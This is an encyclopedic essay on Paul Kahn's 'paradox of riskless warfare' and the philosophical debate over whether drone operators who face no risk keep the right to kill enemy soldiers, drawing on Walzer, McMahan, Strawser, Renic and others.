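# Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare and the ethics of remote and autonomous weapons

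## Kahn's argument that killing in war depends on shared risk

In the essay *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Paul W. Kahn, a professor at Yale Law School, argued that soldiers may kill one another only because each side puts the other at risk. In riskless warfare, one side can kill while its own forces face almost no danger from the enemy. If Kahn is right, a side that fights this way loses the usual moral justification for killing enemy soldiers, even if its cause is good. The argument bears directly on armed drones, because their operators can kill from places where no enemy can shoot back.

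### Why killing a soldier is not murder

Kahn's argument builds on an older puzzle about why the law does not treat killing in war as a crime. In civil life, killing someone is normally murder or manslaughter, but a soldier in war may legally kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong, perhaps a conscript who would rather be at home.

In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf rejects two possible justifications for killing enemy soldiers. Their personal guilt cannot justify it, because opposing soldiers have usually never wronged each other and meet because political leaders sent them. The wickedness of their government cannot justify it either, because soldiers are responsible for how they fight, not for the outbreak of the war.

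Just war theory separates the rules on when a state may go to war, *jus ad bellum*, from the rules on how its forces may fight, *jus in bello*. An army can follow one set and break the other. An aggressor's soldiers might spare civilians and feed their prisoners, while soldiers defending their own country might shoot prisoners.

Most modern work on the subject goes back to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) summarises the rules for fighting that Walzer defends. Combatants must aim only at other combatants, and any unintended harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military objective. Combatants who follow these rules fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for. This principle is called the moral equality of combatants, and it implies that a soldier in an invading army has the same right to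 kill as the soldier who resists the invasion. That sounds wrong to many people at first. The usual defence is that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to judge whether a war is just and have little say in whether it happens.

Under the principle of moral equality, soldiers on both sides may kill. Walzer's explanation is that everyone has a right not to be attacked, but people who bear arms lose it "because they pose a danger to other people" (quoted in McMahan (2012), *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*). *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's point that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless", and that its opposite is "doing harm", not "guilty". In this sense, a civilian who cheers the war on from a café is innocent, while a conscript who hates the war is not innocent as long as he is holding a rifle.

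Kahn's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "innocent", blameless and harmless. On the traditional view, the ordinary soldier is blameless but becomes a target by ceasing to be harmless.

### The Kosovo air war

The background to Kahn's essay is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Yugoslav forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo, and more than 300,000 people had fled their homes by the end of 1998. According to NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)*, the alliance began bombing on 24 March, after diplomacy had failed, to halt a humanitarian catastrophe. It stopped on 10 June, when Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its troops and police from Kosovo.

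NATO counted more than 38,000 allied sorties in those 78 days, including 10,484 strike sorties, and no allied fatalities. Kaempf says more carefully that American forces had no combat deaths, since accidents and friendly fire did kill some people. Either way, the enemy killed nobody on the NATO side. Human Rights Watch's *New Figures on Civilian Deaths in Kosovo War* (2000) estimates that the bombing killed about five hundred civilians in ninety incidents.

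NATO protected its aircrews partly by having them fly high. The Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?*, which set out the issue for debate soon afterwards, described bombing from 15,000 feet and above under "a near zero-casualty policy", which arguably led to more civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch found that NATO used a higher share of precision-guided munitions than any force in an earlier major conflict, though that share was still only about 35 percent. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) repeats the military ethicist Martin Cook's remark that the bombing would have been even more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk.

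The objection that NATO protected its pilots at the expense of civilians is serious, but it differs from Kahn's. If every bomb had hit a tank crew or a barracks and no civilian had died, that objection would not apply, but Kahn would still ask what entitled the pilots to kill the soldiers.

Kahn had also criticised riskless intervention with a separate argument that people sometimes confuse with the paradox. According to a summary in a piece on the war by Slashdot, a technology news site, Kahn thought that riskless warfare for human rights contradicts itself, because human rights presuppose that all lives have equal value, and a state that will not risk its own people treats their lives as worth more than those of the people it has come to save. That argument is about the relation between rescuers and the people they rescue, whereas the 2002 paradox is about the relation between the people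 who kill and the soldiers they kill, and would apply even to a war that had nothing to do with human rights.

Kosovo was not an isolated case. Kahn's essay appeared in the summer of 2002, months after American and allied forces had driven the Taliban from power in Afghanistan. Kaempf counts 40 American military deaths there between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, only 8 of them related to combat. In Kahn's view, riskless warfare was becoming a general feature of American military policy.

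### The argument in four steps

McMahan, a philosopher who rejects the argument, gives a clear reconstruction of it, with quotations from the essay. It comes to this:

1. Combatants do not choose the wars they fight in, so they are morally innocent.
2. What permits one morally innocent combatant to kill another is self-defence, under conditions in which each side imposes risk on the other.
3. In riskless warfare, the combatants under attack do not endanger those who are killing them.
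4. So the permission to kill them lapses, and any further force against them needs the kind of justification that policing needs.

**Combatants are morally innocent.** Kahn argues this on the grounds that soldiers do not decide which wars their state fights, and once they have their orders they do not really decide whether to fight either. People who lack free choice in a matter do not deserve blame for it. This is more plausible for conscripts than for volunteers, who chose the job, but Kahn's argument requires that combatants be innocent. If enemy soldiers deserved to die for what they had done, it would not matter whether they could hit back, just as it does not matter to a court whether a convicted murderer is still dangerous to the judge. Because Kahn sets desert aside, his justification for killing depends entirely on the threat soldiers pose to each other.

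**Soldiers may kill each other in self-defence when both sides are at risk.** Kahn speaks of a "distinct morality of the battlefield", whose basic principle is a right of self-defence that holds only under "mutual imposition of risk". This condition, reciprocal risk, is met when the combatants of each side endanger those of the other. A soldier who fights in self-defence also advances the government's war aims, but this is a side effect and plays no part in justifying the killing.

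The main argument for this principle is that it explains much of the accepted morality of war. It explains moral equality, because soldiers on both sides are in danger and so both may defend themselves. It also explains why soldiers may not kill civilians or prisoners, since, as Kaempf points out, nobody can pass off the deliberate killing of an unarmed person as self-defence. The principle's weakness is that armies mostly fight to win, and attack for that reason, rather than to defend themselves. Kahn has to reply that soldiers' right to kill is separate from their purpose in killing.

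The permission to kill in self-defence also covers the defence of fellow combatants, so a sniper need not be in danger from the particular soldier being targeted. It is enough that the two forces are endangering each other.

**In riskless warfare, the targets pose no danger to their killers.** If a bomber crew flies above the range of every gun on the ground, and nobody else from its side is there, a tank crew below cannot hurt anyone on that side. The tank crew was already blameless, and now it is also harmless to its attackers. That puts it in the position of a civilian, so the reason for sparing civilians seems to apply to the tank crew as well.

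The danger that targets pose varies within a single war. NATO attacked Yugoslavia's air defences first, then escalated. Missile batteries endanger pilots, so on Kahn's principle the opening raids are easier to justify than the later ones. The more the opening raids succeeded in reducing that danger, the weaker the case for the later raids became.

One objection is that the tank crew may endanger nearby villagers even if it poses no danger to the pilots, and in Kosovo the danger to civilians was the reason for the bombing. Walzer's position, which McMahan calls closely related to Kahn's but not identical, can accommodate this objection. In the sentence quoted above, Walzer says that people who bear arms lose their immunity by endangering "other people", and does not require that the endangered people be the ones who shoot. By that wording the tank crew is a fair target. Kahn, by contrast,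 requires the opposing forces to endanger each other. He allows outside intervention if there is already "a prior and continuing symmetrical application of force" between the parties to the conflict, because the intervening army then joins a fight in which reciprocal risk already exists. Much of the later dispute concerns how many real interventions meet this condition.

Kahn argues that without reciprocal risk, the permission to kill in war lapses and, according to the abstract of his 2002 essay, warfare "must become policing". He does not say that a state with overwhelming power must do nothing, but policing needs different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Roughly, police may use force against particular people because of what those people have done or are about to do, whereas an army may attack any member of the enemy's fighting forces.

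The first half of this conclusion follows only if nothing except reciprocal risk can permit killing in war. If soldiers could also become legitimate targets in some other way, such as by taking part in a massacre, there would still be a justification for killing them once the risk was gone. Critics therefore have good reason to attack the second premise, and most do. The second half, that policing is what remains, is a further claim, because one could accept that soldiers have lost their ordinary permission to kill and still doubt that police rules are the right replacement.

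### What is paradoxical about it

No army wants its soldiers to die, and no decent commander exposes them to needless danger. Most people would think less of a commander who wanted them to fight on equal terms. Olsthoorn quotes the American admiral Gary Roughead, who, after watching a demonstration of an electromagnetic cannon with a range of over 200 miles, hoped never to see American sailors or marines "in a fair fight".

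On Kahn's principle, an army may kill because the enemy endangers it. The army is also right to reduce that danger as far as it can, but if it eliminates the danger, it may no longer kill. In *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, Simpson (2015) argues that to the extent that a powerful state succeeds in protecting its own personnel, it removes the legitimacy of its own lethal force. These claims can all be true together, so the paradox is practical rather than logical. An army can pursue an aim that everybody approves of, do nothing wrong in pursuing it (thicker armour, longer-range guns, aircraft that fly higher), and lose its right to kill by achieving it.

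Kahn requires that each side be able to endanger the other, which is much less than an equal chance of winning. He does not object to ambushes, surprise, superior numbers or better artillery. A force of a hundred tanks has a large advantage over a force of ten, but the smaller force can still kill people on the other side. Simpson describes the underlying idea as a "fair fight" constraint, under which the two sides must not be grossly mismatched, but that label fits Kahn badly because he accepts large advantages of this kind.

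In a memoir of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves describes seeing an enemy soldier bathing, unaware of being watched, and deciding not to shoot him. Walzer, who uses the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, sympathises with such reluctance, but Olsthoorn notes that Walzer regards it as the exception and does not think the rules of war require it. Kahn's principle would also seem to allow the shot, because although the bather could do no harm at that moment, he belonged to an army that was killing Graves's comrades every day, and he would soon be armed again.

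Kaempf, who largely accepts Kahn's principle, also applies the condition at the "overall strategic level" and not to the single encounter. He grants that there has hardly ever been a war between evenly matched sides, and that each side always tries to make the contest uneven. But he also says that reciprocal risk requires some symmetry of military capability, which looks too strong. His own figures suggest that risk can run in both directions even when the sides are very unequal. By August 2012 the United States had lost 1,961 military personnel in Afghanistan, against an enemy with no air force and nothing like its technology. Kahn's problem begins when the weaker side can hurt the stronger one hardly or not at all, and few wars stay that way for long.

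The argument also does not depend on whether the war is just. A state may have a just cause and the right under *jus ad bellum* to fight for it, and still have to answer Kahn's question of whether it may kill enemy soldiers when its own face no risk.

### The 2013 version: from self-defence to sacrifice

In his 2013 article "Imagining Warfare", Kahn still treats reciprocal risk as central, but he gives a different reason why it matters. He argues that combatants have a licence to kill because they are willing to die. Walzer had written something very similar about Kosovo in 1999.

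In the self-defence version, the right to kill depends on whether the target threatens the soldier or their comrades. In the later version, based on sacrifice, it depends on whether the soldier who kills has risked their own life. An ordinary battle meets both conditions, so nobody needs to choose between them. But an attack on a sleeping camp is hard to describe as self-defence without appealing to the danger between the two armies as a whole. It is easier to justify as sacrifice, because the attacker has come onto the field and may die there. The later version therefore avoids the difficulty that armies mostly attack.

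The later version also has awkward cases. A drone operator might be willing to die for the country but never have occasion to. If willingness were enough, this operator would have the licence to kill, and riskless warfare would stop being a problem as long as brave people conducted it. To keep the paradox, the later version has to require a willingness tested by real exposure to danger.

The move also leaves the argument with less support. The 2002 argument could draw on the principle that people may defend themselves against an attacker, which nearly everyone accepts both in war and outside it. Outside war, however, hardly anyone accepts that being ready to die gives a person the right to kill. A gangster who enters a shoot-out prepared to be shot has no better claim to kill than one who hides behind a car.

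## Whether a soldier must be at risk to have the right to kill

Kahn's second premise is that one innocent combatant may kill another only because each puts the other at risk. In his foreword to *Killing by Remote Control*, a collection of essays on drones, McMahan tests that premise with the case of a foreign army that intervenes to stop a genocide. Most people think such an army may kill, although nobody is endangering it.

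### The genocide case

Suppose a government is killing an unarmed minority that does not resist, and another state sends troops to stop it. When the troops arrive, the killers have not attacked them and do not plan to. If soldiers may kill only in self-defence, the troops may not fire first. McMahan points out that the killers can then deprive the troops of any justification by ignoring them.

Under this premise, the troops would have no right to shoot until somebody threatened them, even if they were standing in the village with rifles instead of using drones. The premise therefore rules out far more than riskless warfare.

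A defender of Kahn could say that drone operators whose own country is under attack are in danger as its citizens, even if no enemy can reach them at their desks. McMahan accepts that this argument might work for national self-defence, if the danger to each operator is serious enough to make killing a proportionate response. The argument does not apply when a state aids an ally or rescues foreigners.

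McMahan finds Kahn's allowance for joining a fight already under way too narrow, because it leaves out people who cannot fight back. Under it, outsiders might be allowed to help the victims of a massacre if some of them got hold of rifles and began to shoot, but would lose that permission if the killers then disarmed them. It is hard to believe that the right to stop a massacre depends on whether the victims are armed.

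Kahn could answer that the troops should act as police, since he holds that war without reciprocal risk must become policing. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is firing into a crowd, even if the gunman is not aiming at the officer, and the troops could shoot the killers on the same terms. I think this is his best reply, but it concedes a lot, because it allows one person to kill another to protect a third at no personal risk. That permission clearly covers shooting the men doing the killing, but Kahn and his critics disagree about whether it extends to the soldiers who guard the roads or sleep in the barracks.

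### Liability instead of risk

McMahan concludes that any account that makes a war's aims irrelevant to the killing done in it is wrong. His alternative starts from ordinary morality, which has never allowed only the person in danger to use defensive force. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander distinguishes self-defence, in which the victim of an attack uses force against the attacker, from defence of others, in which an unthreatened third party does.

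In both cases, the attacker's conduct makes the force permissible. The attacker has become liable, which means they have lost the right not to be attacked because of what they have done or threaten to do. Liability depends on the target's conduct, so the shooter's safety is irrelevant to it. Revisionist just war theory applies this to soldiers, holding that those who threaten wrongful harm are liable to attack and those who only resist them are not.

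Harry van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, takes a similar view of mutual risk, although he wants an international treaty banning armed drones. He argues that if it would be wrong for a drone operator to kill someone because the whole campaign is unjust, it would also be wrong for the same operator to kill that person in a firefight. Aggressors do not gain a moral right to kill because their victims shoot back.

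Van der Linden's example suggests that mutual risk is not enough to make killing permissible, which is a problem for the moral equality of combatants. The paradox depends instead on whether mutual risk is necessary, and the genocide case suggests that it is not.

Simpson replies that a version of the paradox still arises on McMahan's view. If the weaker side's soldiers pose too small a threat to the stronger side's soldiers, killing them is unjustified, even for someone resisting unjust aggression. That seems right when the enemy cannot seriously hurt anyone, because the killing would then be disproportionate. But on the liability account, it also matters whether the enemy could kill others, such as villagers, even if he cannot harm the pilot attacking him.

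### The price of the rival account

Accepting McMahan's view means giving up the moral equality of combatants, which Kahn's account was meant to explain. Two conscripts may be equally ill-informed and equally careful to obey the rules of war, while one defends his country and the other invades it. On McMahan's view, the defender may kill the invader, but the invader should not be there and may not kill the defender, even to save his own life.

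McMahan welcomes this result. He thinks the belief that soldiers do no wrong by obeying the rules has helped many of them put aside their consciences and fight in wars they thought unjust. Van der Linden also denies that aggressors have a moral right to kill, but he would keep the *legal* right for both sides, so that the two conscripts would be equal in law though not in morality.

M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force pilot whose book *Killing without Heart* van der Linden discusses, fears that without mutual risk, operators will come to see their enemies as guilty, and their enemies will see them as criminals. He reasons that operators who are not under attack cannot see their killing as self-defence. Van der Linden doubts that most soldiers in modern wars ever granted the other side a moral right to kill them. He would rely on training and discipline to prevent abuses.

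The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff challenges McMahan on different grounds, observing that in many modern wars soldiers with a just cause also kill innocent people or contribute to their deaths. A soldier on the unjust side who shoots at these soldiers may therefore be protecting somebody innocent. This restores some equality between the two sides, but only where the soldier under fire endangers civilians. In a review of McMahan's *Killing in War*, Steinhoff (2009) adds that the theory might justify terrorism more readily than McMahan admits. If people lose their protection because they are responsible for a wrong, some civilians may lose theirs too.

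These are serious drawbacks, but none of them is a reason to think that the killer must be in danger. A reader who wants to keep moral equality can adopt Walzer's wording, in which soldiers become targets by endangering "other people", and still drop Kahn's requirement that each side endanger the other.

### Strawser's duty to use drones

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, went further in "Moral Predators" (2010), arguing that a military that can use drones in a just cause often has a duty to do so.

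The argument rests on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that do not violate justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to a potentially lethal risk. The risk is acceptable only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, sets out the steps from there:

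1. In pursuing a morally justified goal, we must minimise the risk to our own soldiers, as long as this does not sacrifice some greater value.
2. Using a drone in place of conventional forces usually reduces that risk.
3. Using a drone usually sacrifices no greater value.
4. So using a drone is sometimes obligatory.

Jenkins supports the first step with a comparison to a police department that sends a person to defuse a bomb when it has a robot that could do the job. Some critics challenge the second step by pointing to the psychological strain on drone operators. Jenkins replies that any harm the operators suffer is surely less than what crews could suffer on manned missions.

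Most of the argument is about the third step. One worry is that drones make it easier to start wars. Jenkins answers that this would sometimes be welcome, as it would have been in Rwanda in 1994. Another worry is that operators come to see their enemies as pawns, but cruise missiles must have had the same effect long ago, and few people think cruise missiles are wrong in themselves.

Kahn's objection also belongs at the third step, and the bomb-disposal comparison does not answer it, because a bomb has no right not to be destroyed. If killing soldiers who cannot hit back wrongs them, a drone strike violates the demands of justice, and Strawser's principle does not support it. The principle therefore cannot refute Kahn by itself, and Strawser needs a separate reason to think that drone strikes do not wrong the people they target.

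In a passage quoted in The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser argues that a fighter with a just cause "owes nothing" to an unjust opponent by way of exposure to risk, and that there is "no chivalrous reason" to fight fair. This argument repeats the liability view, so anyone who rejects that view, and thinks a blameless conscript keeps his claim to life until he endangers his killer, has no reason to accept Strawser's third step.

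Strawser holds that the duty applies only if protecting the operators does not interfere with their ability to fight justly, so it would lapse if working from a screen made them worse at telling soldiers from civilians. According to the same review, he also concedes that drones should not be used if studies show that they make it harder to win over the local population. This second condition matters in practice, since van der Linden reports that people living under drones call the killings cowardly and cruel.

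The principle also requires a good goal. In a Guardian article quoted in a reader's comment on Crooked Timber's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012), Strawser calls his claim "entirely conditional" on a just mission. If American policy is unjust, he writes, then carrying it out by drone is wrong even where another weapon would do more harm. According to the Brooklyn Rail (2016), the obligation to remove soldiers from danger is likewise less compelling when their orders serve an unjust objective. A commander in an unjust war has no good goal and ought to stop fighting.

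In practice, no one can restrict drones to armies fighting just wars. McMahan thinks remote weapons are unambiguously good in the hands of just combatants, but that they may weaken the deterrence of aggression because aggressors can use them too. So a duty to use drones in a just war does not settle whether states should develop or sell them. Jai Galliott has separately questioned whether such a one-sided war can be a last resort.

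Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, who also contributed to *Killing by Remote Control*, argue that drones could make countries more likely to rescue foreigners, because voters are reluctant to risk their own soldiers to do so. This bears on the genocide case, but Van der Linden (2015), reviewing the book, doubts that drones would be much use in a genocide like Rwanda's and notes that Beauchamp and Savulescu used Libya as their example.

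### Steinhoff's objection to extreme asymmetry

Steinhoff sides with neither camp in "Killing Them Safely" (2013), his chapter in the same book. According to the Toronto Review of Books' *Drones in Theory and in Practice*, he argues that using drones is not intrinsically wrong, which puts him at odds with Kahn. But he finds the imbalance of power alarming, partly because it seems to justify terrorist acts by the weaker side.

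Steinhoff disagrees with Strawser on historical and political grounds. Van der Linden reports that Steinhoff's main concern is the long record of racist and imperialist powers killing people who could not effectively resist. Steinhoff writes that those people may think it bad enough to be treated as barbarians, and worse to be treated "like cockroaches on the receiving side of pest control". He proposes that the United States not use drones, to show its enemies the minimal respect that a later reconciliation will need.

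Simpson lists Steinhoff among the writers who hold that a large disparity narrows the right to kill, which is a stronger claim than those the two reviewers report. A state could have good reason to give up a weapon for the sake of a future peace without wronging the soldiers it would have killed. Strawser could even accept the proposal if the loss of respect and trust were bad enough to count as making the world worse.

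### "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die"

In a 1999 essay on Kosovo, Walzer wrote a sentence in italics that, read literally, makes readiness to die a condition of the right to kill. He added that NATO's leaders could not claim "that those lives are expendable, and these not". McMahan is unsure whose lives Walzer meant by "those".

If Walzer meant to include the Serbian soldiers, he was objecting to remote weapons as such, because using one would imply that the target is expendable and the operator is not. McMahan replies that every combatant who tries to kill an enemy makes roughly the same judgement. If Walzer meant only the civilians, he was objecting to risk transfer, which is protecting one's own soldiers in ways that put civilians in more danger. McMahan thinks this objection is largely right but does not count against remote weapons in themselves. He adds that some civilians,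 such as collaborators, may be liable to some harm, and that the people whom an intervention rescues may fairly bear part of its risk.

The civilian reading fits the rest of Walzer's work better. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, Walzer (2016) says that the moral constraints on killing are the same for drones as for other weapons, though low risk tempts governments to relax them. He would hardly have said this if he thought soldiers must be at risk to have the right to kill.

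Walzer's best-known example of accepting risk also concerns civilians. Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Luban (2011) recounts in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that Richards called out a warning first so that any civilians could leave, although Germans might have come out shooting. Walzer thinks we should expect this of soldiers, but he does not suggest that Richards had to take the extra risk to have the right to kill Germans.

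How much danger soldiers must accept for civilians is contested. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of enemy civilians outside its control, because a soldier is "a citizen in uniform". Walzer and Avishai Margalit answered with a hypothetical case in which Hezbollah fighters seize a kibbutz. In successive versions, the hostages are Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, and Lebanese villagers. They think the Israeli army must take the same risks for each group, and Luban defends that conclusion.

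Luban assumes that fighting from a distance is less discriminating than fighting at close quarters. This fairly described bombing from 15,000 feet, but it may not hold for drones. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft because nobody is on board, and can send back detailed images, so it may reduce the danger to both soldiers and civilians. Insisting on manned aircraft "just to prove your valor" could then put both the villagers and the crew in more danger.

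There is some evidence for this. Avery Plaw compared four databases of American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2011. Van der Linden reports that civilian deaths in these databases ranged from about 4 to 24 for every hundred militants killed. He also grants that ground troops on the same missions would have killed more civilians. But Olsthoorn notes that states also use drones where they would never have sent a manned aircraft, and those strikes add civilian deaths compared with no attack at all.

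### Courage and honour

Critics often combine Kahn's argument with the complaint that drone operators are cowards. Christian Enemark did so in an exchange published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He said that killing without mutual risk cannot have the moral standing that killing in war may have, and that drone operators need none of the courage that distinguishes a warrior from other killers.

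A soldier's right to kill depends on their relation to the victim, not on their courage. For example, a brave soldier can murder a prisoner, and a timid one can lawfully stop an attack by firing from a bunker.

*War without virtue?* (Sparrow, 2013) gives the more careful version of the complaint. Van der Linden reports that Sparrow thinks drone operators mostly lack the martial virtues of courage, loyalty, honour and mercy, and fears what will follow if armed forces stop cultivating them. Troops will eventually have to fight on the ground, and Sparrow thinks those virtues restrain young men sent to kill strangers. This worry about the character of armies could be correct even if every drone strike were permissible. Van der Linden finds it weak because it assumes that drone crews' habits will spread to soldiers who are still training for ground combat.

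Even the premise that remote operators face no risk is open to question. In *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, Sparrow acknowledges that his critic Kirkpatrick has usefully drawn attention to the risks operators face and the courage these may demand. Olsthoorn includes post-traumatic stress and moral injury among these risks. He also thinks restraint in using violence matters more to the military profession than accepting danger does.

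Sparrow admits that it is "remarkably hard to unpack" the feeling that killing by video screen is somehow dishonourable. Van der Linden tries to explain it by comparing drones with cruise missiles. A crew that launches a cruise missile from a ship is also safe from the people it kills, yet few people find cruise missiles as disturbing. He therefore concedes that remote killing may not be inherently wrong, and looks for the wrong in the surveillance. A drone crew may watch someone for a long time and come to see him as a person, not just a threat, before killing him.

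## How one-sided a war can be before it becomes policing

Kahn's principle allows soldiers to kill each other as long as each side endangers the other, but it does not specify whose danger counts or how much is enough. An infantryman in ambush, a gun crew ten miles from its target and a pilot over an undefended barracks all kill people who cannot hit back at that moment. Ruling out all three would rule out most modern fighting, but if all three are allowed, there may be no war so one-sided that it counts as policing.

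### Whose risk has to be reciprocal

If the condition applies to each encounter, killer and target must be able to hurt each other during it. If it applies to each soldier's war, both must face danger from the enemy, and pose some, at some point in the war. If it applies to the conflict as a whole, the two forces need only endanger each other. Four cases show how much these readings differ.

| Is the risk reciprocal? | In the encounter | Over the soldier's war | Across the conflict |
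|---|---|---|---|
| A sniper shoots a soldier who has not noticed him | No | Yes | Yes |
| A shell kills an army cook behind the lines | No | No, because the cook never fights | Yes |
| The battle of Omdurman, 1898 | Barely | Barely | Depends on which years count |
| A drone campaign with no troops on the ground | No | No | No |

The sniper's case counts against the encounter reading. Williams (2015) points out in *Distant intimacy* that soldiers have been putting distance between themselves and their targets since the spear and the sling. A rule that each killer must face the victim's weapon would forbid ambushes and nearly all artillery fire. Even Enemark, who has long objected to drone killing for its lack of mutual risk, thinks this rule is too strict. He argues in *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023) that it suits a private duel, but war is violence between political communities.

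Over the whole war, the sniper meets the test of mutual risk, because enemy snipers and gunners are looking for him too. The cook fails it, since he may spend the war thirty miles from the front without firing a shot, yet the laws of war let the enemy shell his kitchen. A defender of Kahn could insist on sparing cooks, but clerks, drivers and mechanics would have the same claim, and a gun crew cannot know who does what in a distant camp. Kahn's defenders therefore need the conflict reading, on which the cook is a target because he belongs to a force that endangers the other side.

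Ordinary self-defence permits force against the person who poses the threat, but on that reading the cook is killed for a threat that other people pose. Kahn's principle was attractive partly because it seemed to rest on self-defence alone. To justify killing the cook, it also requires the idea that soldiers share in the danger their army creates.

The battle of Omdurman, in what is now Sudan, raises the question of how much risk Kahn's principle requires. A Mahdist army attacked a smaller British-led force under Horatio Kitchener that had the new Maxim machine gun. Kaempf gives the deaths as eleven thousand Sudanese and forty-eight on Kitchener's side, or about 230 to one. He calls it a battle without reciprocity, though he concedes that Kitchener's men did face some risk. The battle satisfies Kahn's principle if any real danger is enough, but it fails badly, as do many other battles, if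 the danger to the two sides must be roughly comparable.

The answer also depends on when we say the conflict began, and Kaempf does not say how to choose a starting date. The campaign of 1898 on its own looks close to a massacre. But the same movement had captured Khartoum in 1885 and killed General Gordon and much of his garrison, so a war dated from the 1880s looks like one in which each side could destroy the other's armies.

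Kahn explains why few people at the time saw a moral question in the lack of reciprocal risk in colonial wars. European powers applied the rules of war to each other and thought that "savages" fell outside them. The question arises now because the rules cover everyone and the United States tries to follow them.

Under the low threshold Enemark proposes, a fight counts as war if people on both sides face some physical risk while using violence. He would count a bomber pilot's risk of crashing and a submariner's risk of drowning. But the enemy does not cause the ordinary danger of drowning, so that danger cannot explain why killing the enemy is self-defence. Enemark's more promising suggestion is that a drone operator can share in risk "vicariously" if the strike protects people on the ground from immediate danger, whether friendly troops or local civilians. Once civilians count, however, the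 two forces no longer have to endanger each other, and this view differs little from Walzer's.

### Where Kahn's defenders draw the line

Kaempf thinks the United States has already crossed the line and offers two remedies. Its forces could accept more risk, or they could stop killing, either by using only non-lethal weapons or by arresting enemies as police do. He doubts American leaders would adopt the first and leaves open whether the second is feasible.

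The first remedy faces a dilemma. If the extra risk does not help the mission, commanders would be exposing soldiers to death only to gain permission to kill, which Strawser's principle forbids. If it does help, they have a reason to accept it whether or not Kahn is right. In Kaempf's own example, the risk was meant to help. Under the American counterinsurgency manual of 2006, troops in Iraq were to take more risks to win over the population, and he grants that the motive was to avoid losing the war.

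Kaempf also asks how much asymmetry is permissible and how much rebalancing would be enough, but he answers neither question. This is a serious gap in a theory about a threshold, because a commander who accepted his argument would still not know whether a planned air raid was lawful combat or murder.

Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, replies to Strawser, who had used McMahan's work to dismiss the demand for a fair fight. Galliott thinks the moral equality of combatants is harder to overturn than Strawser's argument suggests. He argues that if asymmetry reaches a certain level, a state may lose its justification for going to war, and some sort of policing may be its only option.

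As Simpson explains the reasoning, war must be a last resort, and a state with enormous technological advantages can usually find another way to right the wrong it has suffered. This is a *jus ad bellum* argument, so unlike Kahn's, it does not depend on what one soldier may do to another. Its weak point is the assumption that a militarily strong state will have peaceful alternatives. A government bent on massacre can ignore a superpower's sanctions just as easily as a small country's, and arresting its leaders might take an invasion. Galliott's "certain level" is also as indefinite as Kaempf's threshold.

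Neil Renic's book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) examines the threshold between war and policing historically, comparing military sniping and manned bombing with American campaigns fought by drone alone. Paul Vicars, a fellow at the US Air War College, summarizes the argument in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*. Renic's central idea is "structural reciprocal risk", the risk that a fighting force imposes as a whole, whatever its individual members can do. It explains why soldiers may attack a barracks or a supply convoy that poses no direct threat to them. A sniper or a bomber crew may be safe during an attack and still belong to a force in danger, but in a drone-only campaign, nobody on the stronger side is in danger anywhere in the conflict zone.

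Renic separates this from the complaint about honour. He thinks drones are slowly gaining acceptance by the standards of the warrior ethos, as earlier one-sided weapons did. The moral problem remains, because in his view all the main theories of just war assume structural reciprocal risk. He includes Walzer's theory, McMahan's, and a contractarian theory in which the rules of war are a bargain both sides accept to avoid total war. The contractarian theory's failure is the easiest to see, because a force that cannot hit back gains very little by agreeing that soldiers may kill soldiers.

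The claim is much less convincing under McMahan's theory, since a person can become liable by posing a threat to anyone. Renic's point is stronger for a low-ranking fighter who has done little and whose group threatens hardly anyone, because it is unclear what would make that fighter liable.

Vicars objects that Renic confuses what war is with what the rules of war permit. If drone-only killing is not war, the rules are still coherent, and anyone who uses them to defend the killing is misapplying them. Vicars notes that the Obama administration justified strikes by the threat that particular individuals posed, which he thinks sounds more like international policing. The objection refutes Renic's claim about coherence but not Kahn's conclusion, and Vicars himself says we should be sceptical of warlike justifications for such strikes.

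### How police rules differ from the rules of war

Calling an operation policing changes what its members may do.

| | War | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target | Any enemy combatant, even one who is asleep | Someone whom an officer reasonably believes to be endangering a life at that moment |
| Arrest | Soldiers must accept a surrender but need not seek one | Officers must try to arrest a suspect where they can |
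| Bystander deaths | Soldiers may cause them unintentionally, in proportion to the military gain | Officers must normally hold their fire if it would endanger bystanders |
| Legal process | No hearing comes before an attack | Suspects are presumed innocent, and a court decides guilt and punishment |

Whether a killing was lawful can depend on which rules apply. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad's airport. Enemark says officials defended the strike as a way both to stop planned attacks and to punish past ones. In a war between the two countries, a general would have been an ordinary target. Outside war, only an immediate threat could have justified shooting him, though past crimes could have justified a trial. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that human rights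 law applied and that the United States had arbitrarily violated Soleimani's right to life.

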